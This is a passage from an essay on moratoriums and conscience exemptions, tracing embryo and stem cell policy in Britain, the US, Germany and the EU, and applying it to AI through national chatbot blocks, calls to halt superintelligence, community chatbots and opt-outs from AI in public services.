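where b is the benefit she expects, p is the probability of serious injury to the child, h is how bad that injury would be, and m is the wrong she sees in the practice even if nobody gets hurt.

A doctor who sees nothing wrong with embryo editing in itself might put the benefit b at 10, the probability of harm p at 0.2, the size of that harm h at 100 and the moral objection m at 0. Her total, b − ph − m, is −10, so she supports the moratorium. If experiments reduce p to 0.02, her total rises to 8 and she would lift it. A bishop who agrees with all her figures except m, which he puts at 15, also supports the moratorium, but he would still support it if the risk fell to zero, because his total would be −5. An opinion poll would count them both as supporters, although only the doctor is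 waiting for evidence. Pollsters could distinguish them better by asking what finding would change their minds.

Israel's cloning ban has had supporters who reject the cloning of people outright and supporters who see a possible use for it. Meir Sheetrit, who chaired the science committee in 2009, thought that cloning new people would be wrong even if it became safe. A report from a bioethics committee of Israel's academy of sciences, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, suggested that cloning might one day give an infertile couple a genetic twin of one parent. Both sides could accept a renewable ban because it did not commit them to an answer on whether safe cloning would be wrong.

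Some moratoriums also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end them. Doctors would need about 300 healthy births in a row, as with the 300 test questions for a country version, to be confident that fewer than 1% of gene-edited children would suffer serious harm. They cannot get that evidence while the moratorium lasts. Animal studies can reduce the uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a child who cannot consent.

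If people object to a practice on moral grounds, a moratorium on it can end only when someone with authority decides to end it. So the declaration should state who will decide, when, and what happens if they don't. If the moratorium expires by default, its supporters have to get a decision to extend it. Continuing by default is safer if one mistake could do permanent harm, but it also lets opponents of the practice prolong the moratorium simply by avoiding a vote.

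### National blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

Governments have suspended AI services for much shorter periods. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. OpenAI then cut off users in Italy.

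In April the authority published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and ask users their age. The service returned on 28 April, after about four weeks, with new privacy notices, an objection form and an age check that relied on users' own answers. The authority gave OpenAI more time to add a stronger age check. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over its earlier conduct, and the company contested the fine.

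The blocks on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were shorter still. In early January 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already complained to the companies and thought their reply relied too heavily on users to report abuse.

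X, the social network that offers Grok, then restricted users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, once its regulator was satisfied with the new safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after 22 days. X had made written commitments, and the government warned that it could block the service again.

All three blocks began in response to specific acts that officials could describe, and ended after the companies made changes that officials could check. The companies also wanted their users back. That incentive was missing in January 2025, when the Italian authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, so the authority ordered a block with no agreed way to end it.

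In the Grok cases, the Indonesian and Malaysian governments objected mainly that people had not consented to the images, an issue that regulators in Britain and the European Union also investigated. Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities and restrict pornography in general, but because the main objection was about consent, X could meet the demand without adopting Indonesian views about sex. If Indonesia had required Grok to treat all sexual images as immoral, X would have had to choose between making a separate version for Indonesia and leaving the market.

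### Calls to halt advanced AI

Other proposals would stop companies from developing more powerful models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but did not specify what finding would end it. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals.

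In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

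These conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 gene editing summit. The scientific condition is about safety, although researchers may find it hard to show that a system is safe before it exists. The public support condition also takes into account people who object on moral or religious grounds to building a mind superior to ours. But the statement does not define "strong" support or specify who would measure it. The 2019 proposal for national consensus would help little here, because a superintelligence that escaped control in one country could harm people everywhere.

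A statute could make such a halt binding. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objected that the bill would cover existing systems. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. As with embryos, legislators have to define what they are banning before it exists. An American law would also not bind developers in China.

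Anthropic has imposed a limited pause on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

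In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the 42-day training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. One company's delay can do little to slow the whole field while its competitors and its own smaller experiments continue. Berg's group faced less of this problem because nearly everyone who could do the experiments stopped together. AI companies that agreed to do the same might break competition law.

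The estimate leaves out some of what Anthropic hoped to gain. Six weeks of extra work would be worthwhile if it made the next model harder to steal or misuse, even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon. But Anthropic will decide for itself whether its filters have improved enough to resume releases. An outside evaluator with a published test would give the public better reason to trust that decision.

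### Suspending an AI product over values

None of these halts would change what today's chatbots tell the couple with frozen embryos. If Anthropic delays training its next model, people will use the current Claude for longer, with whatever values it already expresses. A ban on superintelligence would also leave existing models in use. A community that objects to a chatbot's moral views needs a suspension that covers that chatbot in the setting where the community objects to its use.

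Indonesia's education ministry, for example, could ban AI tutors from religion lessons for two years while schools kept using them for mathematics. The ban would apply to every supplier, so none would lose business to competitors by complying, and school inspectors could check lesson records.

During those two years, researchers could study whether tutors change pupils' beliefs, perhaps with families who volunteered to use one outside school. If they found no effect, some parents would be reassured. A cleric who believes that only a person of faith should teach religion would not be, because the study would not address his objection. Parliament should therefore vote on a date set at the start, after the ministry has published the results. If parliament did not vote, I would let the suspension expire. Otherwise, a temporary rule could become permanent without anyone having to defend it. The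 ministry could restore the suspension if a problem appeared.

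## Sparing objectors from taking part

Unlike a moratorium, which stops a practice for everyone, some embryo laws let the practice continue but try to keep objectors from having to perform it, pay for it or create demand for it. These laws address objectors' complaint that they are being made complicit, and a government can adopt them without deciding whether an embryo is a person.

### Britain's conscience clause

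Section 38 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* exempts anyone with a conscientious objection to an activity the Act governs, including clinic and laboratory staff, from any duty to take part in it, even if their contract requires it. In court, the person who claims the objection must prove it, though in Scotland a sworn statement is enough. An embryologist could therefore refuse to work on research embryos and still freeze embryos for patients.

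The clause covers objections to activities, not to particular people. Frith (2019) notes that professional guidance similarly lets doctors object to a procedure but not to treating particular groups of patients. A doctor may refuse to perform IVF for anyone, but should not offer it to married couples and refuse it to a female couple on grounds of conscience.

The meaning of "participating" is less clear. British judges have read the word narrowly in the Abortion Act. In 1988 they ruled against a secretary who refused to type a letter referring a patient for an abortion, and in 2014 against midwives who objected to supervising staff who took part in abortions. If they read section 38 the same way, it would protect a nurse who refuses to discard embryos but not one who refuses to book the disposal.

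The clause causes little disruption at British clinics because few people who think IVF is wrong choose to work there. Exemptions are more disruptive when many people claim them. In Italy, more than 60% of gynaecologists refuse to perform abortions, and some hospitals cannot offer them.

### The American ban on federal money

The Dickey–Wicker Amendment, the US funding ban of 1996, is meant to spare objecting taxpayers from funding embryo research. Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* reproduces the text, which covers "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed".

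The words "in which" became important after scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A privately funded team could destroy the embryo and pass the cells to a team with a federal grant. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer advised that the second team's work would be legal, because it did not itself destroy an embryo. Critics replied that funding this work kept to the letter of the law but offered a financial reward for destroying more embryos, according to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004).

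The lawyer's reading eventually prevailed in court. Before that, though, a federal judge froze funding for all embryonic stem cell research in August 2010, and an appeals court temporarily lifted the freeze in September, according to Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future of Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. Of 370 researchers in a survey described in California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 said they were delaying embryonic stem cell work and 34 said they were moving away from it. In 2011 the appeals court ruled the funding legal, partly because Congress had kept renewing the amendment knowing that the government paid for such research, according to Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research*.

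### Bush's cut-off date

President George W. Bush wanted to fund some stem cell research without rewarding anyone for destroying more embryos. On 9 August, Bush (2001) announced in *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* that federal money could support work on the 60 or more existing stem cell lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made". A line is a population of cells descended from one embryo. Scientists could not use federal money to study any line derived after that day.

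To see why the date matters, suppose that a laboratory would gain v if the government accepted a new line for funding, and that it puts the chance of this at q. Its expected reward for destroying an embryo is then

q × v

With no cut-off date, q might be close to 1. Under Bush's rule, q was zero for every new line, so taxpayers could fund research on an old line without giving anyone a reason to destroy another embryo. But q stays at zero only while laboratories believe the date will never move.

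A fixed date also becomes more restrictive as science advances. The Spokesman-Review reported an estimate that only 8 to 23 of the expected lines turned out to be usable. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* explains that scientists who wanted to study newer lines had to raise private money and set up separate laboratories with their own staff and equipment. Salon (2004) pointed out that Bush could hardly accept newer lines without abandoning his moral reason for the rule. He vetoed bills to accept them in 2006 and 2007, and President Obama abolished the cut-off date in March 2009.

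Bush's rule divided the people it was meant to satisfy. In the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *President Bush Boldly Defends Life* (2003), the evangelical leader Charles Colson and the bioethicist Nigel Cameron called it principled, but thought funding work on existing stem cell lines left room for "serious ethical disagreement". Christianity Today's *Stem Cells* reported that opponents of abortion were split, and that some thought the rule rewarded the destruction of embryos after the fact.

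The 1996 ban seems to have satisfied objectors better. The CMDA, an American association of Christian doctors and dentists, argues that the ban's renewal under both parties shows a consensus against spending taxpayers' money on such research. It also values the ban for discouraging scientists from destroying embryos. The ban serves that second purpose only if the research declined rather than finding other funding.

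### Where the research went

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much American scientists would have published without Bush's rule. It compared the number of later papers citing the main early studies of embryonic stem cells with the number citing early studies of RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields took off at about the same time, but the rule affected only stem cells. American stem cell output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, mainly because of scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

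In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) compared shares of the world's publications over a longer period and found no significant overall effect.

| Share of publications | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
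| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Germany (one of the 10) | 4% | 8% | 7% |

The two studies are compatible, since both found an early lag followed by a recovery. The table suggests that restrictive national rules hold research back much more than limiting one source of funding does, although countries that restrict embryo research may differ in other ways.

Part of the American recovery came from state governments, which spent $250 million on embryonic stem cell research in 2007. Publications rose in states that had started funding early and fell in states that never did, and California produced 30% of the American total. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* reports that state funding at times exceeded federal funding. A Californian who objected to the research was therefore spared from paying for it through federal taxes but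 still had to pay for it through state taxes.

The rule did slightly reduce the work that objectors most wanted to stop. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that American scientists lost ground in deriving new lines, which involves destroying embryos. But scientists in permissive countries concentrated more on this work in the same years, so the rule may not have reduced the number of embryos destroyed worldwide.

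### Germany moves its date

Germany applied the same idea to imports. Its Stem Cell Act, in force since July 2002, at first allowed scientists to import only stem cell lines that foreign laboratories had derived before 1 January 2002. Because that date was earlier than the law, nobody could have destroyed an embryo to take advantage of the law. Taupitz, in *The German Stem Cell Act*, explains that scientists also had to show that their project had an important aim and that they could not achieve it with other cells.

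The old lines soon hindered German researchers. Laboratories had grown the lines on layers of animal cells, which made them too risky to use in patients, and suppliers often had contractual rights over German results. German scientists also risked prosecution if they joined foreign projects that used newer lines. By April 2008 the authorities had approved only 29 projects, according to *Position zum Stammzellgesetz* (2008) by VBIO, an association of German biologists.

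Germany's national ethics council split three ways in *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (Nationaler Ethikrat, 2007). Fourteen members, including Taupitz, wanted to replace the cutoff date for imported stem cell lines with a check that nobody in Germany had prompted the making of each line. They argued that foreign scientists produced new lines for their own reasons and were not counting on German demand.

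Nine members opposed any change to the cutoff date. They replied that the 2002 law had tolerated a wrong that nobody could undo, but admitting newer stem cell lines would mean accepting new wrongs and benefiting from them. Hermann Barth, a Protestant theologian, shared their view of the embryo but was willing to move the date, partly because officials can check a date more easily than they can check a scientist's influence on a foreign laboratory.

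On 11 April 2008 parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007, by 346 votes to 228. The bill (Deutscher Bundestag, 2008) described this as a one-time change. The new date was again in the past, so no laboratory could rush to meet it. But q was no longer zero, because a laboratory that derived a line in 2009 could reason that a parliament that had moved the date once might do so again. A leading supporter of the bill told Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, that the compromise could survive only if the date moved once, but no parliament can bind its successors to such a promise.

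The change probably caused few additional embryos to be destroyed, because German demand was small and one cell line can supply many laboratories. The dissenters had expected calls for further extensions, yet more than fifteen years later the date had not moved again. The change mainly damaged trust. The council's majority acknowledged that some members of parliament had voted for the 2002 law only because of its strict date and penalties. Six years later, those members lost one of the terms they had agreed to.

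### The European Union separates two steps

Germans also pay for stem cell research through the European Union. In 2006 governments had to agree on a research budget for the next seven years, although their laws on embryos conflicted. The European Commission promised not to propose funding for any project that destroyed embryos, including to obtain stem cells. Later work on the cells could still receive money, but only in countries where it was legal. Five governments voted against the deal. The EU has kept this distinction between destroying embryos and working on the cells in its later research programmes.

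The EU's rule, unlike Bush's, has no cut-off date. A laboratory can derive a line with national money this year and use an EU grant to study it next year, so the prospect of a grant could encourage it to destroy the embryo. A grant can also free money for deriving the line. If a laboratory has €300,000 of its own and needs that much for each step, an EU grant for the study lets it spend its own money on the derivation.

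Many objectors were dissatisfied. A petition called One of Us collected more than 1.7 million signatures to end EU funding of any activity that presupposes the destruction of embryos. The Commission declined to propose such a law in 2014, and EU judges upheld its decision. In Germany, the majority of the ethics council cited the EU programme in arguing for lighter penalties. They thought it problematic to threaten German scientists with prison while German taxes helped pay for similar research abroad.

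### Is it hypocritical to use the cells?

The nine German dissenters described the charge of hypocrisy this way: people want the results of stem cell research without getting their own fingers dirty. Some critics compare importing the cells to buying stolen goods. The council's majority answered that buying stolen goods keeps thieves in business, whereas using an existing line does not normally lead anyone to destroy another embryo. Taupitz adds that making something is different from using it, and that IVF in Germany relies on knowledge that foreign scientists gained by destroying embryos. That last point may not reassure a consistent objector, who could conclude that IVF is tainted too.

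Distance from a wrong does seem to matter in other cases. A surgeon may transplant a murder victim's kidney without approving of the murder, as long as nobody killed the victim for it. Her position would be worse if she planned her work around a steady supply of murder victims, even if she never encouraged a killing. Three of the German dissenters, one of them a Catholic bishop, similarly argued that benefiting from a past wrong might be defensible, but that relying on others to keep repeating it was not.

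The Vatican's 2008 instruction on laboratory techniques is stricter with researchers. It argues that scientists who disapprove of a wrong contradict themselves if they use material obtained through it, even if they had no part in the wrong. But it lets parents accept a vaccine made with cells obtained this way if their child's health is in danger, as long as they make their disagreement known. It also considers employees who had no say in choosing the cells less responsible than the people who chose them, so even committed opponents can accept that there are degrees of complicity.

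### Community models and family settings

Religious communities can now offer their members a chatbot of their own. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism from a library of Church documents and cites them. Qatar's Fanar, built by a university research institute, can draw on Islamic texts to answer religious questions. Believers can use these tools to get moral advice without going to a secular chatbot.

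AI systems built to serve a faith can also misrepresent it. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group, introduced an AI priest called Father Justin, which reportedly told a user that a baby could be baptised in Gatorade. Within days the group changed the character from a priest to a layman.

Few communities can afford to train a capable model from scratch. One version of Fanar started from Google's open-weight model Gemma. Someone who objects only to Gemma's answers may be satisfied once further training has changed them. But someone who objects to how companies make such models, for example by copying books without permission, faces the same problem as the German importers. A community could set a cut-off date and use only open-weight models published before it, so that no developer could expect the community to adopt a new one. Those models would fall behind newer ones, and members would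 soon ask to move the date.

Families can also change the settings of a general chatbot. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting parents link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. Parents can then reduce sexual and violent content, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and keep the teenager's conversations out of training. The last option reduces the family's complicity, because those conversations no longer help train the next model. At launch, none of the settings let parents choose how ChatGPT discussed God or marriage, so the controls did little for parents who worried mainly about the values it conveyed.

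Neither a community model nor a family setting affects what everyone else uses. A girl who asks Magisterium AI about marriage still has classmates who ask ChatGPT, and a teacher who may plan lessons with it. If a general chatbot gradually changes what most people consider normal, it will influence her through them even if her parents keep her from using it. These options let someone who thinks that ranking embryos with AI is wrong in itself avoid taking part, but they don't stop the practice. Section 38 does the same for a person who believes that embryo research kills human beings.

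### Refusing at work and withholding public money

After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI writing software. Unlike objectors under the British clause, they do not have to prove a moral objection, so no judge has to assess their sincerity. American employers must also accommodate workers' religious practices unless doing so would substantially burden the business. That could help the Catholic nurse who objects to booking embryo disposals, as long as a colleague can take over.

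Governments can also refuse to pay for particular kinds of AI, as the American order on ideologically neutral models does for federal purchases. The EU's defence fund is a closer parallel to the stem cell rules. It may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control, but member states can still develop such weapons with their own money. Taxpayers who object are spared from funding them only at the European level, just as Californians who objected to stem cell research were spared only at the federal level.

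A funding ban would have even less effect on the chatbots people use every day. American biologists depended heavily on federal grants in 2001, yet they found other support within a few years. Private investors already pay for nearly all the training of leading AI models. A ban could still keep taxpayers from contributing to a model they consider immoral.

### When one system becomes hard to avoid

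Exemptions work when the objectionable task is a small part of a job. Suppose a nurse has 200 tasks a week, and four of them involve disposing of embryos. Her colleagues can take over those four. But suppose the hospital runs all 200 tasks through an AI system, and she objects to using it, perhaps because it also ranks embryos. Excusing her would leave her with no work, so in practice she could refuse only by resigning.

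Clients of public services have even fewer alternatives, since they can't take a benefit claim to a rival welfare office. European data protection law limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. An office can satisfy that rule by having an official genuinely review the AI's recommendation. The review protects people from errors, but it doesn't help a claimant who wants no AI involved.

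Some communities already avoid widely used technology. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel use "kosher" phones, rabbi-approved models that block the internet. They can still claim benefits with these phones if the benefits office answers calls. If the office moved all claims to an online chatbot, they would have to break their community's rule or give up their benefits.

Denmark has sent most official letters digitally since 2014, but people who cannot use the system can get an exemption and receive paper. A similar exemption from AI should also cover people who object on grounds of conscience, without making them prove their beliefs to an official. If 2% of 100,000 claimants chose the exemption and a clerk needed 20 minutes for each claim, the office would need about 670 hours of work a year, less than half of one full-time job. At 30%, it would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs.

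The office would also have to make sure that people who chose a human clerk weren't penalized for it. If a claim took three days through the AI system and three months through a clerk, only people with savings could afford to object. Publishing both waiting times would let objectors see whether they were being treated equally. The office would need to give enough clerks regular practice at processing claims without the system, because the exemption would be useless if nobody knew how.
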